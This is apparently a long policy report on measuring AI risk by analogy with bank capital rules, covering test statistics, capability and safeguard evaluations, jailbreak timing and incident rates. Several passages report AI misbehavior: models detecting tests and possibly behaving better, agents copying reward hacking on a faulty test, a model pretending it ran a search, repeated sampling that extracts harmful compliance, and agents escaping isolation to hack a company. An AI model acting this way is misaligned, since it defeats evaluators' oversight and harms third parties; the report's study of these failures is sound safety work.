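The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion has a business indicator component of €270 million. If it loses €18 million in an average year, its loss component is also €270 million, so the multiplier is 1 and it holds €270 million in capital. If its losses double, the multiplier rises only to 1.24 and the capital to €335 million. With no losses, it would still hold €146 million.

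This formula replaces the earlier attempt to estimate the worst year in a thousand from the bank's own data. It assumes that bigger banks have bigger disasters, and that banks with many ordinary losses are more likely to have large ones. Countries may fix the multiplier at 1, as the European Union and Britain have done, which leaves size as the only proxy for risk.

Specialists objected immediately to the 2016 proposal, which had the same structure with different weights. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, found it unstable and insensitive to risk, and preferred to standardize the banks' models. Risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse complained in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the formula created no link between what managers do and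 the capital their bank must hold. They had an interest in the outcome, but the complaint still largely applies. If a bank repairs its controls today, its capital requirement falls only as old losses drop out of the ten-year average, and doesn't fall at all where the multiplier is fixed at 1.

An AI supervisor could copy the part of the formula that depends on size, using a developer's computing power or number of users. The Committee could set the percentages at 12% or 15% because banks had reported their losses for years, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate equivalent percentages.

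### What a clean test result proves

AI testers have one advantage over banks in gathering data, because they can run a model a million times in an afternoon instead of waiting for losses to occur.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

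95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n

Three million trials without a failure put an upper bound of about one in a million on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out a rate that high. To show with the same confidence that a model will average less than one failure a year at that volume, a tester would need about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure, equal to three years of actual use.

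*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on a million variations of school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate was still 5.3 in a million at 99.5% confidence (it would be 3 in a million at 95%). A computer can easily mark such answers, but even 10,000 trials is a lot if each one is a day-long task, or an answer about a pathogen that a biologist has to assess.

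### What aviation software taught

Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago. The target for civil aviation's most critical systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, there is about a one in ten chance that a given system fails catastrophically at least once.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy running, the wait would average 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would average 114 years.

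They also considered a shortcut: fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that people use rarely and can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a trial takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Test time therefore depends on how many trials a tester can run for each real use. A chatbot with a billion uses a day is about the worst case, while a model that makes one important decision a day might be testable to a high standard if the trials resemble the real decisions.

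Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for a further t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. An observer who claims after such a test that the system will typically last a million hours must have believed that before the test began.

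The paper applies the same reasoning to a good track record. If a method has produced n safe systems out of n, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this formula, a developer with ten safe models has a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh falls short. The formula assumes complete ignorance at the outset, which is debatable. It also assumes that the eleventh model is like the other ten, which is optimistic when each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

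Computers have since made trials much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and observed that the doubt had shifted from whether enough trials could be run to whether the equipment that runs and marks them could be trusted. If an automatic marker overlooks one kind of failure, even a billion trials won't reveal it. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the budget.

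### Four assumptions that AI breaks

The 3/n bound assumes that the system stays the same, the trials resemble real use, failures are independent and no one is trying to cause them. Aircraft software meets these conditions only approximately, and AI models are further from meeting them.

A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or search tools at any time without changing its name. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) counts all of these as part of the tested system, so a change to any of them can invalidate evidence from earlier tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior across several ChatGPT models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted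 the instructions and perhaps because users changed what they asked.

The failure rate also depends on what people ask. Zhao cites a model that scored 91% on one set of reading questions and 55% on another, so its overall reliability depends on the mix. Tests for dangerous behavior usually consist of difficult or hostile questions, which help find faults but are a poor guide to how often they occur. Models can also often recognize these tests and might behave better during them, which was not a concern in certifying autopilots. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests and mislabeled only 5.4% of real conversations.

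Better data can fix much of this. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from real conversations and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 took these simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. But only the developer has the recent conversations. Forecasts based on an older public collection were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on the developer's data.

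When failures cluster, a test is less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a tester collects 2,000 responses from 20 long conversations, and responses within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 2,000 responses contain about as much information as 40 independent ones.

AI agents that work together can also pass failures on to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when a shared file showed that a teammate had cheated and that the result had been accepted.

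Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where the honest agents gave no warning, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. If each agent had cheated independently with a probability of 2%, a network would have had about five cheats, and almost never as many as 30 cheats.

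The result may not hold in other settings, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. One of the six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Still, testing these agents one at a time would have given no warning of what they did in a group. Supervisors could ask for tests on groups, but each group counts as a single trial. Even if cheating had spread in none of the 12 networks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of networks in which it spreads would have been 22%.

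Dependence also weakens backup systems. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses and a second model misses one failure in 100, the pair lets through one failure per million uses, but only if the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explained that separately written programs often fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the next one fail. Two AI models trained on much the same text could easily fail on the same inputs.

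The last assumption is that no one is trying to make the system fail. Random testing estimates how often a bad input turns up by chance, but an attacker looks for one and then uses it repeatedly. Simply repeating a plainly harmful request may be enough. Angell and colleagues put 313 such requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Current commercial models are much harder to break, but they too can give different answers to the same request. Banks also face thieves, but they have decades of records of fraud losses, which show how often thieves succeed.

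### Estimating rare behavior from ordinary tests

Researchers have tried to get past the 3/n limit by learning more from each trial than whether the model passed or failed. A model that refuses a request 100 times may still have a small chance of complying, and a tester can often measure that chance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by a team at Anthropic, measured the chance of a harmful answer for many requests and looked at the highest values. These rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The most dangerous request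 in 100,000 should then have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60. A tester who had seen nothing worse than one in 10,000 would therefore have reason to expect harmful answers after release.

The team fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test and compared the forecasts with results from larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They forecast for samples up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a service with a billion uses a day would require a much longer extrapolation. They also assumed that users after release ask the same sort of questions as testers, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

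Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, which many banks also used for operational losses. They extrapolated 100-fold in that test, while the bank with 100 losses had to extrapolate 200-fold. They could then draw the larger sample and measure their error, but no bank could collect a thousand years of losses to do the same.

Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version and weight each answer to correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the original counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to one wording of a request. Harmless-looking changes to the wording moved the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

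*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, using only the model's answers. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly bad answer, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and so on for four stages, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. The tester doesn't have to wait for it to turn up by chance. The team tested the method only on answers that were far too long or repetitive. They used artificial prompts and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

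The simulated conversations at OpenAI come closest to forecasting real use. Williams and colleagues predicted how often each of the 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after a release, then counted the actual cases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst was for cases in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35, a 21-fold error. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviors that changed substantially.

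Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

These methods can therefore estimate some behaviors that occur once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, and supervisors could reasonably ask developers for such estimates. They work when the behavior has a small but measurable chance of appearing in a test and a grader can recognize it. An AI system that escaped human control might do so only with abilities or access it never had in testing, in which case the ordinary test results would show no trend to extrapolate.

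### What more data would not repair

Mehta, who wants to adapt bank-style ratios to AI, concedes four further differences from banking.

A bank's accounts have to balance, so an auditor who finds that a loan doesn't exist knows that the bank has overstated its capital by the same amount. Better records would let an auditor confirm how much computing power an AI developer used or how many hours it spent on testing, but these figures don't have to balance, and no similar rule connects a model's abilities to its safeguards.

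Supervisors can also watch a bank's share price for signs of trouble between its published accounts, but AI risk has no equivalent market price. An AI developer's share price would be a poor substitute even with excellent data, because shareholders care about harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company has to pay for it. Stricter liability would make the price reflect somewhat more of the danger, but no company could pay for the worst outcomes, so the price would still leave out most of the harm they would cause.

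AI capabilities change over weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. The Basel formula averages ten years of operational losses, whereas OpenAI's simulation study covered four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time a supervisor had a good record of one model, most users would have moved to another. More data helps only if evidence about one model also applies to the next. The OpenAI forecasts suggest it does for common misbehavior, as long as abilities and tools don't change too abruptly from one model to the next.

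Finally, AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. When depositors panic, a central bank can lend a bank the cash to pay them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds, which was higher than the market value, and the panic subsided. A central bank can therefore still help after a supervisor has underestimated how much cash a bank needs. Mehta sees no similar tool that could be used after a misaligned AI system spreads, and better measurement would not provide one.

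Mehta also answers the objection that ratios without these foundations would give false assurance. He proposes treating the numbers as provisional and testing them in exercises before relying on them. That is sensible, but provisional numbers can last a long time once firms have built systems around them. The largest American banks were still using the Advanced Measurement Approach in December 2026, nine years after the Basel Committee abandoned it.

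## Capability and safeguard tests as measures of danger

AI developers already base release decisions partly on tests, so a supervisor would ask for those results first. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including which harmful tasks it can perform. Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections keep people from using the harmful abilities.

### From a threat to a release decision

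Anthropic publishes one of the fuller accounts of how this works. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and it reports each new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) covers two versions of one model. Fable is available to everyone but blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer blocks and is available only to vetted users.

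The procedure starts from a threat. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team working on a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the project would otherwise need.

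Nobody can test this directly, because the test would be to build a weapon. Anthropic instead scores models on smaller tasks that resemble parts of the work. For CB-1, these include two long virology tasks, a set of virology questions with images, and a test about DNA suppliers' checks on orders. For CB-2, specialists work through scenarios with the model and rate its help, and Anthropic compares the model's performance at modeling and designing RNA sequences with that of 57 people.

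Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model that refuses a question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly. For much of this work Anthropic therefore used an earlier version of the model without the safety training, though even that version occasionally refused. Anthropic also gave the specialists web search and research tools.

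For the CB-1 tests, Anthropic compares the scores with marks that it regards as notable:

| Test | Notable mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA-order checks | All criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, so it treats the model as if it does. The protections include classifiers (programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report a way around them, and security against theft of the model.

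The decision on CB-2 depended much more on judgment. Specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic decided the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted advanced biology work.

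Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached the same two conclusions about the company's next model. One reason was that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses. Comparing a model with its predecessor is sensible and takes little work, but modest changes can add up to a large one over several models.

A supervisor should be wary of the 0.81 in the table, which is only 0.01 above the threshold. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions, the scores of two older models changed even though the models had not. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic rightly attaches no importance to such differences, but a supervisor applying a legal threshold of 0.80 would have to.

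### Thresholds that differ and move

Other developers use different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a threshold based on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 doesn't specify a baseline year. A model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

A company can also change its own threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes in company terms, records that CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It is now about whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. That may be right, but verdicts from before and after the change are based on different wording.

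People can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it includes a number. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. In early November it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

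Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but did not work on the report. METR had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. So although the threshold of two is clear, outsiders cannot check which side of it Anthropic is on.

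### The length of task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete with a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

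METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on every task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve that can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

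If a model completes ten-hour tasks half the time and two-hour tasks 80% of the time, b is about 0.86, and the same curve puts 99% reliability at tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Which figure matters depends on the danger. A model that fails half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but it would not be good enough for a power company.

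GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, which is the task length at which it was estimated to succeed half the time. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The average therefore understates the danger if the dangerous task is one that the model always completes.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November, the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, were completing tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

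Individual readings are much less certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends are 13 months of progress apart. The test set had become saturated, meaning that the model could do some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit lay. David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it published an update with far longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

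The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, its estimates for the same models changed by −57% to +55%.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders have been able to check its work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

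*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's chart places equal multiples at equal distances, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that models are getting better at a steady rate in every sense.

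Ordinary work is also messier and harder to mark than these tasks. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own internal use. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a different index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but estimation error probably doesn't account for a gap that large.

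### Trials with people

A model increases the danger of misuse if a person can do more harm with it than without it. The most direct way to test this is to give the model to one group and not to another.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off.

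Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes in all, though, too few to detect a subtle effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had. The researchers also pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

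By then, models had beaten experts on written biology tests. The trial is good evidence that such scores overstate what a beginner can do with a model in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because developers had replaced the models by the time the results appeared and people have since had more practice using models.

Smaller exercises are quicker but show less. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests the model compensated for much of the missing expertise. But there were only five teams, and the exercise compared types of biologist, so it doesn't measure how much the model added.

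It may also get harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two models. METR gave people eight hours of working time to make a piece of training software run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, but a supervisor could reuse the design with each new model, using a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

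### How well the safeguards hold

The simplest safeguard measure is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. By late 2025 this measure was close to saturation, with Claude Opus 4.5 responding harmlessly to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test. An average can also hide important changes in particular areas. Anthropic found that in longer conversations, Opus 5.5's safeguards had improved for biological weapons but worsened for surveillance and influence operations.

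The result also depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes one test with deliberately difficult requests and another with requests typical of real use. A supervisor would want both, because the first is closer to what a determined attacker would send and the second to what the public would send.

A system that refuses every request would get a perfect score for blocking dangerous ones, so tests also need to measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a billion conversations, it would block 9,900 dangerous ones and miss 100, but it would also block about a million harmless ones, or about 100 for every dangerous one blocked.

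This is why developers loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A supervisor who only counted blocks would have recorded a large drop in protection, but the actual change in danger depends on how many of the removed blocks had stopped anything dangerous.

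Another measure is how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on nearly any harmful request in a given area. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that it had found one in every system it tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

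That is a 40-fold improvement, and hours are easy to understand. But seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, who can then pass the method on to people with no skill. The figure therefore measures the expert time needed for the first break-in and is a poor guide to the effort needed for later ones. It also depends on how good the experts are and what they already know.

If testers give up without breaking the safeguards, the 3/n rule for clean test results gives only a lower bound on the average time needed to break them. After 300 hours of failed attempts, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that the average is at least 100 hours. That assumes the same chance of success in every hour, but attackers learn from each other, and a new technique can make earlier testing irrelevant.

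MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities, offers the nearest thing to a common grade. Its AILuminate benchmark puts thousands of prompts to a system in twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to weapons of mass destruction. Software then counts the responses that break the benchmark's rules. The official prompts are secret, so developers can't prepare for them. Most of the grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two fairly small open models:

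| Grade | Share of rule-breaking responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

If the reference system breaks the rules 2% of the time, a system at 1.1% and another at 2.9% both get a grade of "good". When MLCommons published its first grades in December 2024, no system earned "excellent".

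Because the reference is fixed, the grades would fall if every developer became careless. But if MLCommons switches to a safer reference, a system's grade can drop even though the system hasn't changed. The prompts also imitate fairly unsophisticated users, so a good grade isn't evidence that a system would resist attacks by the experts in London.

### How the tests measure up

No current test meets all five conditions for a number that a supervisor could enforce.

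| Measure | Same for every firm | Outsiders can check it | Moves with the danger | Hard to game | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' weapons tests | No | Rarely | Until saturation | No | The developer decides |
| METR time horizon | Yes | Mostly | Indirectly | Partly | None |
| Human trials | Not yet | If published in full | Most directly | Mostly | None |
| Harmful requests answered | No | Partly | Weakly | No | None |
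| Expert hours to a jailbreak | No | By repeating the test | For misuse only | Partly | None |
| AILuminate grade | Yes | Partly | For everyday misuse | Partly | None |

Capability tests are easiest to game when the developer runs them, because it can lower the score by giving the model poorer tools, less computing time or fewer attempts. Economists could show that German banks' own models underestimated risk by comparing the estimates with actual defaults. But a developer that underestimates a dangerous ability may never find out, or may find out only through a disaster. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its own assessment.

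Even a candid developer can discount a test result when no consequence is fixed in advance. In a test of its ability to run covert influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and the model's targets were simulated. Both objections are fair, but the simulated targets were part of the test's design from the start, and a bank can't set aside its capital ratio after seeing the result.

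Even with a perfect test of ability, supervisors would need a risk model to get from a score to expected harm.

### Common protocols, outside testers and margins

Several of these weaknesses have partial remedies. Firms could run the same tests in the same way. The former officials writing for the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that developers pay for shared testing tools through a body like MLCommons, while funders outside the industry pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". This separation is a good idea because whoever writes the definitions can decide most of the results in advance. Firms would have more reason to game a common test than any of a dozen private ones, so part of it would have to stay secret.

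To deal with saturation, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Once the best models reach the top of one benchmark, harder ones still distinguish them, so the scale can stay useful for years. It is better for tracking trends than for judging individual models. For example, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on it. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work, and Fable scored 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

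Using outside testers reduces the incentive to test less thoroughly, but they need time and independence. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. A single time-horizon measurement typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR received no payment, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not aim to check whether the model had reached any particular threshold in Anthropic's policy. Its work is useful as a second opinion on the model, but a supervisor would still have to check Anthropic's decision.

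Supervisors should compare a safety threshold with the upper end of a trial's error bars, because a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't by itself rule out a large effect. The biology trial reported such a finding, but its error bars extended to a 2.6-fold increase in a novice's chance of success. The trial therefore can't show that the 2025 models would meet a rule against doubling that chance, though it could show that they would meet a rule against tripling it. Using the upper end also gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, which usually have narrower error bars.

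Safety margins allow for the remaining error. Suppose a supervisor wants strong protections in place before any model has a horizon of 100 hours, and tests every three months. At the current pace, horizons grow about 1.8-fold between tests. The measured horizon could also be too low by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the two gives about 4, so the supervisor should require the protections once a model's measured horizon reaches about 25 hours.

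Developers already use margins, though less formally. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against weapons misuse without having proved that the models were dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not rule the danger out. Adding a margin blocks more biologists, so a company under commercial pressure will be inclined to shrink it.

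### Triggers and trends

A test that shows a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than a test that fails to find one, since the tester may have missed an ability the model has. Capability results can therefore trigger more protection, but they are a poor basis for allowing less. They work best when the model exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions, and no plausible change of software would reverse that. The 0.81 on the long virology task should be checked with another test before anyone acts on it.

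A universal jailbreak is probably the best trigger available. It either works or doesn't, and a second tester can confirm it quickly without knowing how long the first one searched. The supervisor can attach an obvious consequence, such as a deadline for the repair followed by a new attempt to break in. Human trials could also serve as triggers if supervisors use the upper end of the range, but they are too slow and expensive to run for every release.

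The time horizon, Epoch's combined index, the hours needed for a jailbreak and the AILuminate grades depend too much on the choice of tasks, testers or reference models for a supervisor to base a penalty on a single reading. Their trends are more reliable, and a supervisor can use them to decide when to order the expensive tests. A rule requiring a new round whenever the time horizon doubled would currently mean three or four rounds a year.

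## Incident and near-miss rates

An incident record, which shows what models have already done rather than what tests suggest they might do, is the nearest thing AI has to a bank's loss history. By autumn 2026 there were plenty of incidents to record. In July, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

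To compare developers, a supervisor would need to turn such events into a rate:

incident rate = incidents ÷ exposure

Calculating an incident rate requires a definition of an incident, a complete count, and a measure of exposure, meaning the number of chances for an incident to happen.

### Two developers

Suppose developer A reports 12 incidents in 10 billion sessions, and developer B reports 4 in 1 billion.

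| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 4 |
| Sessions | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Reported rate per billion | 1.2 | 4 |
| Share of incidents detected | 10% | 100% |
| True rate per billion | 12 | 4 |

Company A reports more incidents than company B, but at a lower rate. If A detects only a tenth of its incidents and B detects all of them, A's true rate is higher, at 12 to B's 4. The true rates would be equal if A detected 30%. A supervisor who doesn't know what share of its incidents A detects therefore can't say which company is safer, even if the other figures are exact.

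Chance also matters with so few incidents. If both developers had the same true rate and detected every incident, B would still have at least 4 of the 16 about 5% of the time.

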